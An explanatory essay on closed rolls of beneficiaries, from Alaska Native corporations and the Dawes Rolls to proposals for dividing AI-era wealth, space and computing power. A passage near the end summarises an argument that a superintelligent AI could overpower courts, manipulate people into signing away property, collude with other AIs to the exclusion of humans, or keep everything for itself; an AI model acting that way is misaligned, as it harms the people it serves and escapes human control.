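# How one-time lists of beneficiaries treat people born after the cut-off date

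## Closed rolls and the people born after them

A closed roll is a list of beneficiaries that a government, company or trustee draws up once and then closes to new names. Governments have used closed rolls to divide tribal land, settle claims and hand out shares in state companies. Some proposals for sharing the gains from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would also use one.

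A closed roll divided the Berntsens, an Alaska Native family from the village of Old Harbor. In the late 1990s Darrell Berntsen, aged 28, received $6,000 in one year from his Native corporations, the companies that Congress created in 1971 to settle Alaska Natives' land claims. His sister Carrie, 25, received nothing. Each person on the 1971 roll had been given 100 shares in a regional corporation, but the roll left out anyone born after 18 December of that year. Brown reported in *The Next Generation* that the money was only part of what bothered Carrie. She could not attend the corporations' meetings or vote for their directors, and people called her and her younger siblings "afterborns". Their father, who sat on the board of the village corporation, called the question of admitting them a "Catch-22 situation".

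A cut-off date, such as the one that separated Darrell from Carrie, is the date on which a person must be alive, or by which they must be born, to be on the roll. Later-born people are those who would have been on the roll had they been born earlier. When Congress ended federal supervision of the Klamath Tribe in Oregon, it closed the tribe's roll at midnight on 13 August 1954. The US Code retains the rule under *Membership roll; closure; preparation and initial publication* (2014): "no child born thereafter shall be eligible for enrollment". Rules in the Code of Federal Regulations for preparing tribal rolls define "living" as "born on or before and alive on the date specified", so a child born after that date does not count as living, even if they are alive when the money is paid.

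The opposite of a closed roll is a yearly recount, which lists everyone eligible each year, including newborns. A middle option is to keep the old list and issue new shares to people born later. This causes dilution, meaning that each holder's payment falls because more shares draw on the same assets. If a company pays out D dollars to n equal holders, each gets D/n. If m newcomers receive equal shares, each holder gets D/(n + m), so every earlier holder loses the fraction m/(n + m) of the old payment. In Brown's example, $1 million split among 4,000 shareholders comes to $250 each, and among 8,000 it comes to $125. This calculation assumes that profits stay the same, but Arctic Slope, a Native corporation that enrolled its shareholders' children, kept its dividends from falling by earning more.

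### Dividing a stock and paying out a flow

A trustee who makes a one-time distribution of assets faces a different problem from one who pays out income every year. Inheritance law addressed this difference long ago, because people often leave money to a group that can still grow. The High Court of Australia considered such a gift in *Crane v Crane* (1949). Arthur Crane died in 1932 and left the residue of his estate to the children of his brother George, who had three at the time. Each would take an equal share at 21, or on marriage if a daughter married earlier. The eldest, Gordon, turned 21 in June 1939. George's second wife had a son, William, in July 1942. The court held that the class had closed when Gordon turned 21, so William, born three years later, got nothing.

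Justice Dixon's reason was that George might father another child as long as he lived, and each birth would cut every share. Without the rule, the trustees could not have worked out even a minimum sum for Gordon, so they could have paid him nothing until his father died. Closing the class when the first child qualifies sets a minimum share, because later births cannot reduce the shares, though a death may increase those that remain. HMRC's *Capital Gains Manual*, written for Britain's tax inspectors, gives the same explanation and adds that many wills and deeds expressly exclude the rule.

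For income, Dixon adopted a different answer, taken from an earlier Australian judgment. Trustees can divide each parcel of income among whoever belongs to the class when it arrives, since a child born next year takes nothing out of this year's payment. The class closes only for that division, so in effect it is recounted every year. The drawback is that the capital has to stay whole. Nobody can take out a portion and sell it, and somebody must manage the fund on behalf of people who cannot yet check up on the manager.

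Another way to include everyone is to wait until no more beneficiaries can be born. In *Austin's Estate* (1934), a Pennsylvania case, Judge Gest had to decide whether an only child who had come of age could take a trust fund of about $51,600 while his mother, aged 46, might still have another baby. Gest wrote that he would have preferred to keep the fund intact until her death, but precedent obliged him to hand it over. He quoted Lord Loughborough, a former Lord Chancellor, who had observed that a convenient reading of a will is "convenient only to the parties who profit by it".

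A family can eventually stop waiting for more births, but a tribe or a nation has no last birth, so anyone who wants to divide its capital must pick a date and accept that people will be born after it. The Native corporations are a less clear case. Each keeps its land and businesses undivided and pays dividends out of profits. Its directors could, arithmetically, recount the people entitled to a share every year, so a closed list of shareholders needs some other justification.

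### Reasons for closing a roll

Governments usually want settled claims to stay settled, and closing a roll ends the argument over who belongs on it. The Klamath law gave the tribe six months to submit a proposed list and provided for appeals, after which the roll became final. Closing a roll does not save money for a payer who has promised a fixed sum, because the total is the same however many people share it.

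If the payment makes up for a wrong, there is also a case for paying the people who suffered it. *Inheriting rights to reparation* (Butt, 2013) describes and then attacks the usual view, which is that compensation repairs one person's loss, so the right to it ends when that person dies, whereas a right to the return of taken property can pass to heirs. This view supports a closed roll less than it first appears to, because a list of everyone alive on a certain day includes a baby born that morning and leaves out a grandmother who died the week before, after suffering the wrong all her life. Where the loss was land, the claim also looks more like one for the return of property, which can pass to heirs.

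Holders themselves have an interest in keeping later births from shrinking their shares. In the Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021), Hallie Bissett, director of the association of Native village corporations, called falling dividends "a scary thing" for people who have set their budgets, and some elders in rural Alaska live where paid jobs are scarce. Gerad Godfrey, a former board member of Afognak Native Corporation, argued that new shareholders would take part of a return that others had gone without to earn. Afognak's original shareholders left their early timber profits in the company, which used them to build a government contracting business. By 2021, a holder of 100 shares was receiving about $20,000 a year. Godfrey, who was born in 1972, grew up watching three older siblings collect dividends, but he still opposed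 new shares and expected descendants to inherit in time, as he had.

An open roll also gives families more money for each child. In the company with $1 million and 4,000 adult shareholders, a couple draws $500. If enrolling children doubles the list, a childless couple drops to $250, a couple with two children stays at $500 and a couple with four rises to $750. A spokeswoman for NANA, a Native corporation that was adding about 275 children a year, told Brown that individual checks were smaller than they would otherwise have been, but many families' total dividend income went up. Whether this would lead anyone to have another child depends on how the payment compares with the cost of raising one. Holding back a newborn's share until adulthood would weaken the incentive. Even if no one has more children as a result, an open roll transfers money from small families to large ones.

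### Reasons against

Children are still born into a group after its roll closes, and eventually most of its members are people who are not on the roll. In some communities, excluding them breaks an older rule of ownership. Rosita Worl, an anthropologist on the board of the Native corporation Sealaska, told Brown that leaving children out conflicts with the law of the Tlingit people of southeast Alaska, under which anyone born into a clan was one of its owners.

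Closed rolls can limit access to land as well as dividends. Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old Iñupiaq father of four in the Arctic town of Utqiagvik, was renting a Quonset hut with a septic tank that sometimes overflowed when the Anchorage Daily News wrote about him. The local village corporation had received 340 square miles of land around the town and made its original shareholders eligible for house lots. Gatten owned ten shares, inherited from his mother, but could not yet use the program. The older people who held most of the votes already had access to it.

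If the company cancels shares when their holders die, fewer and fewer people own land that Congress or a tribe may have meant to last for generations. Letting people inherit shares avoids this, but holdings soon become unequal. Two original shareholders can leave an only child 200 shares, or 40 each if they have five children. Bissett inherited three shares in Cook Inlet Region Inc., and her quarterly dividend was sometimes $20. After a generation or two, a person's stake depends heavily on how many siblings they have and on their relatives' wills, neither of which has much to do with the list's purpose.

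### Whether people not yet born can have a claim

People who do not yet exist hold no rights today. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, they will hold rights once they are alive, their interests at that time will determine what those rights are, and present decisions can damage those interests. This does not require a right to be born. Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, defends dividing rights to the natural world equally among all people, present and future, with some departures from equality to relieve disadvantage. To the objection that nobody can divide property among unknown heirs, he replies that executors already do this when a will provides for unborn grandchildren, by making an educated guess. Heirs can also share the use of a holiday home without dividing it.

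The non-identity problem is harder to answer. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so almost any change in when their parents conceived would have produced someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people living in the poorer period would almost certainly never have been born. If their lives are worth living, the choice did not make them worse off, and if an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, it did not wrong them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts how the same reasoning threatens claims to reparations by descendants of slaves. It also applies to closed rolls, because a settlement that moves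 land and money through a whole people changes marriages and the timing of births. A woman born twenty years after the settlement might well owe her existence to the terms that exclude her.

The philosopher James Woodward replies that a person can object to how others treat her even if it did not make her worse off. If a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard, the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Parfit doubted that this settles the matter, because we might presume that someone glad to be alive waives the right in question, much as surgeons presume that an unconscious patient consents to a needed operation. Defenders of Woodward's reply answer that a person may fairly complain about an act she does not wish undone. Others redefine harm as leaving someone below a decent standard of life,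 whatever the alternative would have been. This definition protects later-born people who are poor, but on its own it does not help comfortable people who were left off the roll. Axel Gosseries instead separates duties of fair distribution from harm altogether. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, is sympathetic but argues that if harm still has moral weight of its own, the duties owed to people whose existence depends on the decision will be weaker than those owed to people who already exist.

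Closed rolls often allow a simpler answer to the non-identity problem, which depends on whether the claimant had been conceived when the benefit was withheld. Butt builds on work by George Sher and Bernard Boxill, who noticed that refusing compensation after a child's conception can harm that child in the ordinary sense. In Boxill's example, two freed slaves who were never compensated conceive a daughter, and she grows up poorer than she should have because the government still refuses to pay them. The same reasoning applies to dividends. Carrie Berntsen was an adult when directors set the payments that went to her brother, and a share of them would have left her the same person with more money. The non-identity problem therefore has little force against a complaint about exclusion from yearly payments. It has more force against a complaint about assets that trustees divided before the claimant's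 conception, but it does not apply to children who were already in the womb on the cut-off date. How large a share such a complaint would justify is a separate question.

### Routes in for later-born people

Later-born people can still gain through inheritance, gifts, new shares, a reopened roll or public spending. Inheritance takes nothing from other shareholders, but the heir has to wait for a death. A gift can come sooner but leaves the giver with fewer shares. According to CustomsMobile's notes on the Alaska statute, Congress added an adult shareholder's brothers and sisters to the relatives who could receive stock in 1992, so Darrell could have given Carrie some of his. The head of Cook Inlet Region Inc. told Brown that he expected most later-born people to get stock by inheritance or gift. Yet in more than 25 years these had raised the company's count of shareholders only from 6,280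 to a little over 6,900, and some of the new holders, like Bissett, had very few shares.

Issuing new shares works faster. Since 1988, an amendment passed by the US Congress has let regional corporations issue stock to Natives born after the cut-off date. NANA did this and grew from 4,900 shareholders to nearly 10,000. New stock dilutes the holdings of all existing shareholders, who have to approve the change. Where there is no stock to issue, a legislature or tribal government can reopen the roll and add names. Either step may just move the cut-off date to a later year. Doyon, a corporation in Alaska's interior, enrolled people born through 1992, so a child born in 1993 was left out, as Carrie had been.

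Publicly funded schools and clinics can serve whoever lives nearby without a roll of shareholders. Many Native corporations also offer descendants jobs and scholarships, whether or not they own stock. These benefits don't give descendants a vote, however, and the directors who grant them answer to the shareholders.

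## AI proposals and whom they would count

Most plans for sharing the gains from AI would pay whoever qualifies each year, so they do not need a closed roll. A closed roll becomes likely when a plan divides assets instead. Some writers want to divide assets on a scale no government has ever handled, such as future computing power, the Sun's light or other galaxies. They think people may struggle to earn a living once AI can do most paid work, so they want everyone to own part of whatever replaces wages.

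### Dividing space and computing power

The most detailed scheme is in Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters announced the plan in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". An epilogue and a supplement on governing space cover what happens beyond Earth. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main story because they worried that an auction to settle "who gets how many galaxies" would put off policymakers in Washington.

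The epilogue proposes giving people claims on space resources, as shares they may sell or give away. The supplement considers making holders wait before their first sale. The epilogue also accepts that rich people may come to control much of space by trading assets on Earth for other people's claims.

A rough calculation shows why people might sell. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and eight billion people split them equally, each person gets two and a half. If all those galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, about $500 trillion, one galaxy would sell for $25,000. Plenty of people would accept that for something they will never visit, much as many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s. But if most of humanity tried to sell at once, there might only be enough money on Earth to buy a small part of what was offered.

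Someone born after the claims went out would have to buy one, inherit one or receive one as a gift, unless a later release included them. Inheritance might not help much, because Alexander supposes that people have probably conquered aging by this stage of the plan. On earlier closed rolls, shares passed to heirs or lapsed when their holders died. If holders live indefinitely, neither happens, and people born later might never inherit a claim.

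An equal division of computing power would work in a similar way. Suppose everyone alive today received an equal share of all the computing power that humanity will ever control, to use as they liked. If minds can run on computers, a share would provide years of life as well as goods. Some holders would use part of their share to create new people. Because the list of recipients closes on the first day, anyone who came later would get no share of their own and would depend on what their creators gave them. A holder who created enough people would eventually run out of computing power.

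*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) probably doesn't propose another closed roll, though it resembles one. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than their share would have to rent the excess from other people, who would each set a price for their own share. The state would match the panel owner with the cheapest available share and send a bill. The rent would give everyone a basic income, like Alaska's yearly dividend from oil.

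The post contains no rule for newborns, but it raises the problem of a person who makes a million copies of themselves and profits from "the new smaller sunslices". Slices would only get smaller if the state recounted the population. A recount would work for sunlight because using this year's light takes nothing from next year's, so the state can divide it among whoever is alive, as Justice Dixon's trustees could divide income. Shares would also stay large as the population grew. One nine-billionth of the Sun's output is about 40 million gigawatts, roughly 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. If the population grew a thousandfold, each person would still have about twice today's world total.

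Equal division among the living is only one possible rule. Space could go to whoever controls the most powerful AI, in which case later-born people would get what the owners chose to leave them. Or an AI could use resources wherever they do the most good, with no preference for the living. Later-born people would probably do best under that rule, but the living have less reason to agree to it. Resources could also go to the people who did most to make the future turn out well, and Plan A's epilogue mentions setting aside 10% for those who behaved altruistically. Rewarding past conduct also creates a closed list, because nobody born afterwards can have earned a share.

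### Children, copies and the case for a fixed date

The main argument for a fixed date is that an open list rewards whoever adds the most people to it. Suppose every newcomer gets an equal share, and a group that makes up 1% of the population grows by 3% a year while everyone else's numbers stay level. The group would hold half of all the shares after about 155 years, and a plan for dividing galaxies has to last far longer than that.

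Copying would be much faster than having children. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes the risk that a simulated person, a mind that runs on a computer and has the same legal rights as anyone else, could buy a large amount of computing power, run a million copies, exploit the market in sunlight and then archive all the copies but one. With nine billion people already on the register, the extra million would reduce everyone else's share by only about 0.01%, but the copier and the copies together would hold a million times as much as before. If the person made nine billion copies instead, the copies would take half the Sun.

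Making a copy is profitable as long as the copy's share of income is more than it costs to run. If a yearly income of R is divided equally among N people, including copies, each receives R/N. If many people make copies independently, none of them worries much about shrinking the shares they already have, so the population grows until R/N falls to c, the yearly cost of running a copy. For example, suppose nine billion people share $90 trillion a year, or $10,000 each, and a copy costs $1,000 a year to run. The population would grow tenfold, to 90 billion, and everyone's share would fall to $1,000, including those of people who never copied themselves.

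A cut-off date prevents this, because copies made after it get no share. But the date has to be in the past when the authorities announce it. If people get a year's notice, they have a reason to make copies or have babies before the list closes, and to keep a dying relative alive until then.

The list could perhaps stay open if all copies of one person counted as a single person. This works well enough for someone who runs a million copies for an afternoon. It is harder to apply to two copies who have lived apart for thirty years and have different friends and memories. If they still count as one, each has half a share through no choice of their own. Counting them as two after some number of years would again let people gain shares by copying themselves, only more slowly. People could also get around the rule by creating minds that are not copies of themselves but always spend and vote as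 their creators wish. A law against forcing one's values on one's offspring might prevent this, but all parents shape their children, so a court would have to decide how much influence is too much.

Another answer is to require whoever creates a new person to provide that person's share from their own, as the equal division of computing power does. This removes the profit from copying. But a child's start in life would depend on what the parents owned and how many siblings there were, and parents who had sold everything would have nothing to hand on. A government could require anyone who wants to run a new copy to give it a minimum share first. If the same rule applied to ordinary births, poor people would need permission to have children.

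The copying argument is therefore strong against automatic shares for copies and much weaker against shares for ordinary children. A pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes years to raise, so nobody can produce a million children to collect a dividend. A government could give a share to every child born to human parents and leave whoever makes copies to provide for them. Some cases would fall in between, such as a company that raised large numbers of children from artificial wombs, but such cases don't seem a good enough reason to exclude everyone born after the cut-off date.

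### If colonists had divided America in 1700

Suppose American colonists had met in 1700 and divided equally among themselves all the wealth their country would ever produce. About twelve generations separate them from people alive now. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that their descendants always married into families of the same size and that parents divided their shares equally among their children. In families where every couple had two children, a descendant today would hold as much as an original colonist did. In families where every couple had four, holdings would have halved with each generation, leaving a descendant today with 1/4,096 of a colonist's share. Families that left everything to the eldest son would have kept their estates whole and given the other children nothing. People whose ancestors all arrived after 1700 would own nothing unless someone had sold or given them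 a share.

A division of the future among people alive in the 2030s or 2040s would have the same defects, and starting with equal shares would do little to excuse them. Supporters can reply that the division needs the agreement of the living, who could refuse to cooperate if they got nothing, whereas people who don't yet exist can't refuse anything. This may well explain why an agreement would favor the living, but it is less convincing as a reason why the agreement would be fair, since the colonists could have made the same argument.

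One way to test for fairness is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be born early or late. They would be very unlikely to give everything to those born early. But someone who knows they were born early may see no reason to accept the test. They might still want their own grandchildren and great-grandchildren to have something, and many people already support taxing inherited wealth for the benefit of others. If voters kept the power to tax, a first division among the living would not have to be final, because they could tax the original holders to give each newcomer a share.

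The colonists would also have known very little about what they were dividing. *Carving up the future* makes a similar point about Spain and Portugal. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months the two countries agreed on a line that divided the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of where the line ran. The people already living in the lands being divided had no part in the negotiations.

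Governments could divide space in the same kind of hurry. *Carving up the future* suggests that officials short of time would copy wording from existing documents, and it urges people to start drafting now. If so, a careless phrase such as "everyone alive" could pass from a blog post into a treaty and exclude people born the next day without anyone having discussed them.

### Bans on sale and later releases

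A ban on selling claims would stop rich people from buying up everyone else's. American law already prevents people from signing away their future Social Security benefits, and a similar law could ban the sale of claims on space, including any loan or thousand-year lease that amounted to a sale. But the ban would also block trades that both sides wanted. Someone on Earth, for example, has little use for a few acres of Mars but could not sell them. A reader of *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggested letting people commit their share directly to a project, such as terraforming Mars or settling Alpha Centauri, so they could use it without selling it.

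A ban on sales does little for people born later, though. It protects the first holders from losing their shares, but it gives no one else a share and removes the chance to buy one. New people could get shares only if another rule returned some to the common pool, and a rule that did this when holders died would return few if holders had stopped aging.

Plan A's supplement considers allocating resources in stages, which could help later-born people more. A tenth of all resources would be handed out at the start, another tenth after a hundred years, a further tenth after a thousand, and so on, leaving 70% unallocated after a thousand years. Alternatively, people might divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for a later generation to allocate. If stars were spread evenly through space, the first shell would hold seven times as much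 as the sphere inside it, so most of the resources would remain for later.

Staged release helps later-born people only if each stage has its own count. If the second 10% went to the holders of the first 10%, or to their heirs, the roll would still be closed, and its benefits would just be distributed in installments. Even with a fresh count, a person born ten years after the first release who died at 85 would miss the second. Copiers would also know when each count was due and could have their copies ready.

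The long gaps between releases give people time to notice mistakes and change the rules. If copying turned out to be a serious problem in the first century, they could address it before the second release. The danger is that the first holders would be the ones changing the rules. After a century of exclusive use of the first 10%, they could be much richer than everyone else, and they would have a strong incentive to claim the rest.

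### Whether anyone would honor the claims

All of these schemes assume that ownership will still mean something once superintelligence exists. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it probably won't. People own things because somebody with enough force upholds their claims, and a superintelligent AI would have more force than any court or army. The Spanish, for example, had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. An AI that kept to the letter of the law could still get people to sign their property over. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, as countries do, but humans would not be parties to that agreement. An AI that cared about people would also have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

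Replying in the comments, Alexander agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is working against human interests. But companies currently try to make AI follow a written specification, obey national law and avoid doing harm, and he thought they might succeed in getting a superintelligence to do the same. Policymakers would then ask it for advice, and existing institutions, including money, might carry on. Rich people would want to keep them, and the transition would be too fast for anyone to replace them.

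A closed roll would matter most if AI enforced existing law, a possibility Alexander raises. The AI would then enforce even a list that officials had drawn up in a hurry, and people left off it could not hope for enforcement to lapse. The list would matter much less if AI redistributed wealth according to its own idea of what is good. If AI kept everything for itself, nobody would have a share, regardless of when they were born.

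### Whose wishes an AI would count

An AI that acts on human wishes also needs a list of the people whose wishes count. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The obvious choice for the list is everyone alive when the AI starts running.

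Setting a cut-off date gives people a motive to influence who is alive on that date. They could give their own values more weight by prolonging the lives of people who share them, or by killing people who don't. The date would also be as arbitrary as it is for any other closed list. Updating the list whenever someone was born or died would avoid that, but the AI might never reach an answer, because the group of people it starts from would keep changing.

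One response is to choose a cut-off date and accept that people born later are not counted. Living people care about their descendants, so an AI acting on their wishes would look after later people too, perhaps very well. But this is weaker than having their own wishes counted. Darrell Berntsen could have wanted the best for his sister Carrie, and she would still have had no vote in the company.

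The AI could also work in two steps, first determining whom living people would want to include after reflection, then starting again from the wishes of that larger group. The living would still decide, but they would be settling a general rule about who counts instead of voting for their own side. The extra step would achieve nothing if they remained selfish after reflection, and it might be unnecessary if they were generous, since they might include later people anyway. They could also define the group so broadly that it included everyone who might exist, in which case hypothetical people could outvote real ones.

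### Funds that pay every year

Bills and policy papers written for present-day governments are more modest, and their wording generally leaves room for later births. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes it as a bill to give the public "a 50% ownership" of the country's largest AI companies. Each company would pay a one-time tax of half its equity, in shares, but the fund would pay people every year. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, new companies would pay the tax when their annual sales reached $200 million.

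Accounts of the bill describe its recipients differently. Fortune (2026) reported yearly checks of $1,000 to "every American", and Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* describes annual payments "to Americans". In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the dividends go to "taxpayers", a term that would exclude nearly all babies if taken literally.

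Sanders's figures suggest that "every American" includes children. He expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to yield 5% a year, or $350 billion. That is enough to pay $1,000 each to 350 million people, slightly more than the population of the United States, including children. If the fund paid only adults, each would get about $1,300. The summary also says that "all Americans benefit" and mentions the Alaska Permanent Fund, which paid $1,000 to every Alaskan in 2025. If "every American" is meant literally, a child born in 2040 could receive a payment that year.

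Even a list open to everyone could leave people born later with very little if the money does not last. Fortune described the 5% as a dividend that the AI companies would pay to the fund, whereas Newsday (2026) described it as one that the fund would pay to the public. The two are equivalent only if the companies pay the fund that much cash. If they put their profits into new data centers instead, the fund might have to sell shares to pay the promised dividend. A fund that earned 3% a year and paid out 5% would lose half its value in about 34 years.

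In June, Roll Call wrote that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but that some people in the AI industry supported the general idea of sharing AI profits with the public.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper. *The robot tax, rebranded* says the fund "hands every citizen a direct stake in AI-driven growth" and pays out the returns as dividends. "Every citizen" includes newborn citizens and excludes foreign residents of any age. The meaning of "direct stake" is less clear. If it means a yearly payment from a common fund, citizens born later are included automatically. If it means shares in a personal account, they are included only if the government keeps opening accounts and finding shares to put in them.

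Plan A includes a yearly payment, the Citizen's Dividend, as well as its claims on space. Voters create the dividend in response to AI taking over most white-collar work in the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's account, it begins in 2033 at $25,000 "per person per year" and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because the plan ties it to the production of computing power. Both figures allow for a steep fall in prices. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review that largely endorses the plan, instead gives the dividend as $45,000 in 2032. "Per person" would ordinarily include children, unless the government set a minimum age.

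With growth this fast, newcomers would cost existing recipients almost nothing. The payment rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years, or about eightfold each year. If births added 1% to the number of recipients, everyone else would lose about 1% of a payment that had just multiplied by eight. The plan also assumes few newcomers. A footnote, quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, explains that the average person's wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s partly because the human population "isn't increasing much". That seems a safe assumption about births over ten years, but it would fail if simulated people became citizens and could copy themselves, since each copy would be another person to pay.

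In these plans, a person's nationality affects the payment more than their date of birth does. Plan A pays a smaller Citizen's Dividend to people outside the United States, which a comment under *Job-less Utopia* attributes to the authors' wish to keep the scenario plausible. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, argues instead for a global dividend system. She worries that the wealth from AI will end up in few hands just as people lose their wages. A global system would remove the exclusion by country, but somebody would still have to decide at what age the payments begin.

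### Shares in citizens' own names

Under universal basic capital, citizens would hold shares instead of receiving payments from a fund. They could sell their shares to buy a house or start a business, and a later government would find it harder to take the shares away than to cut a dividend. But direct ownership also makes it easy to create a closed roll by accident.

Suppose the government divided the $7 trillion of stock in Sanders's fund equally among personal accounts for 350 million people. Each person would get shares worth $20,000. A girl born the next day would have no account. If the stock had stayed in a common fund, officials could include her by adding her name before the next payment. With personal accounts, they would have to find another $20,000 for her. They could buy shares with tax money, or have the companies issue new ones, which would dilute everyone else's. They could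 also try to take shares back from the first holders, but some would have already sold them and spent the proceeds.

About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so giving each one $20,000 would cost $72 billion. That is expensive but possible, at about a fifth of the $350 billion that Sanders expects his fund to yield. If the shares doubled in value, an equal stake for a newborn would cost $40,000, and the first holders would already have received dividends.

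The government could recover most of the cost by issuing life-only shares, which it cancels when their holders die. Around three million Americans die each year, so it would get back about $60 billion in stock to pass on to newborns. It would have to forbid sales, however. Otherwise people could sell their shares shortly before they died, and either the buyer would lose everything when the seller died or the government would get nothing back. A life-only share that nobody can sell gives its holder an income and perhaps a vote, but it won't help anyone buy a house, which makes it quite similar to a yearly dividend.

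Keeping the assets in a common fund has risks too. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose a commission of seven people, subject to the Senate's approval, to run the fund and vote its shares. A future Congress could change the commission's instructions, spend the dividend on something else or stop paying it. People who hold shares in their own names are better protected against this, partly because ownership is hard to change, but that difficulty also keeps out people born later.

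A tax that companies pay every year would make it easier to include newcomers without taking anything from existing holders, because it would bring in new money each year. *The robot tax, rebranded* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed such a tax in 2021. His American Equity Fund would have taxed big companies at 2.5% of their market value each year. OpenAI's 2026 paper dropped the rate. Sanders's tax would bring in a great deal of stock at the start, but after that only from companies that had newly reached $200 million in sales.

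## The Dawes Rolls of the Five Tribes, 1898 to 1914

The United States divided land that the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole nations held in common, and gave each person on a list a piece in their own name. A plan for personal accounts would divide a common fund in the same way. The five nations' land now makes up eastern Oklahoma. The lists are called the Dawes Rolls after Henry Dawes, the Massachusetts senator who chaired the commission that compiled them. The National Archives, in *The Dawes Rolls*, counts more than 101,000 names on them.

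Before the rolls, a child born into a tribe acquired the same right to share in its property as every other member. Justice Van Devanter of the US Supreme Court described this arrangement in *Gritts v. Fisher* (1912), a case about Cherokee children. The tribe owned its land and money as a community, and members shared in them for life but could not sell that right or leave it to their heirs. Nobody held a fixed share, so a birth did not reduce anyone's holding.

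Settlers wanted the five nations' land, and many had already moved onto it. In 1889 the government opened neighboring land to settlers in a land run, and a year later Congress organized that land into Oklahoma Territory. The Choctaw Nation's *A New Chahta Homeland* (2021) describes how this increased the pressure on the nations to divide their own territory. From 1893, the Dawes Commission negotiated with the nations on behalf of Congress, which wanted them to give up their governments and split their land into allotments, parcels assigned to individual members. To assign these, officials needed to know who the members were.

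The commission took applications in 1896, but that round proved invalid, so it started again in 1898 under the Curtis Act. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs later recounted that the act defined the tribes as the people on the final rolls "with their descendants thereafter born to them", plus anyone who married in under tribal law. Congress therefore expected children born after the rolls closed to belong to the tribes, but it did not promise them land.

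### How a name became a parcel

Appraisers valued the land first, so that members would get equal value rather than equal acreage. Each enrolled Cherokee was due land worth as much as 110 average acres. Each Choctaw or Chickasaw, whose land the government valued together, was due the value of 320 average acres. One person might get 80 acres of very good farmland and another 500 acres of rock, and some parcels lay far from where their new owners lived. Each allotment had a homestead part to live on and a surplus part to make money from. At first, members could not sell or lease their land without federal approval.

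In the Choctaw and Chickasaw nations, the government held back townsites, timberland, and coal and mineral land from allotment. It planned to sell this land and pay out the proceeds per head. A place on the roll therefore brought a parcel of land and an uncertain series of later payments.

The commission held hearings in fourteen Cherokee towns, and heads of households had to come in person to enroll their families. Some full-blood Cherokees refused because they opposed breaking up the land. According to Jo's *Dawes Roll (1898–1914)*, officers arrested one of their leaders, Redbird Smith, in 1902 and made him register. The commission then enrolled his followers without their consent, but it did not always find their babies.

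### Three cut-off dates in five years

Each agreement set its own cut-off date: 25 May 1901 for the Creeks, 1 September 1902 for the Cherokees, and 25 September 1902 for the Choctaws and Chickasaws. The Cherokee agreement stated that "no child born thereafter" could enroll or share in tribal property. If an enrolled Cherokee died before 1 September, the right to an allotment of 110 acres lapsed. If the death came after that date, the government made the allotment in the dead person's name and it passed to the heirs.

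The commission then took years to finish dividing the land. Children were born while some of it was still unassigned, and tribal leaders asked Congress to add them to the rolls.

Congress first opened the rolls to later-born children on 3 March 1905. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs set out the terms for each nation. Choctaw, Chickasaw and Creek children born after the earlier cut-off dates could enroll if they were living on 4 March 1905, as could Choctaw and Chickasaw infants whose parents had missed the first deadline. Parents in these three nations had 60 days to apply, while Seminole parents had 90 days to apply for children born before 4 March 1905.

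The act moved the cut-off date but added several new restrictions. It did nothing for Cherokee children. Among the Choctaws and Chickasaws, it covered only the children of citizens "by blood", which excluded the children of the Freedmen, people once enslaved in these nations and their descendants. It also required that the Secretary of the Interior had already approved a parent's enrollment. A report that the Interior Department later gave Congress, reprinted in Access Genealogy's *Acts of a Supplemental Character*, called this last condition probably unintentional. Many parents with good claims were still waiting for a decision, and their children were excluded because "the administrative machinery had moved more slowly" for their families than for others.

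Congress tried again with an act of 26 April 1906, which admitted children who were minors living on 4 March 1906, including those whose parents' own cases were pending, and gave parents 90 days to apply. The new act covered Cherokees, whose council had asked for their children to receive equal shares or, failing that, enough money to put them on roughly the same footing. But its section on children named only four of the nations and left the Seminole cut-off date unchanged, so a Creek baby born in June 1905 could enroll but a Seminole baby born that week could not. The act also excluded some orphans, because a parent who had died just before the cut-off date for adults was never enrolled, and the child could not qualify without an enrolled parent.

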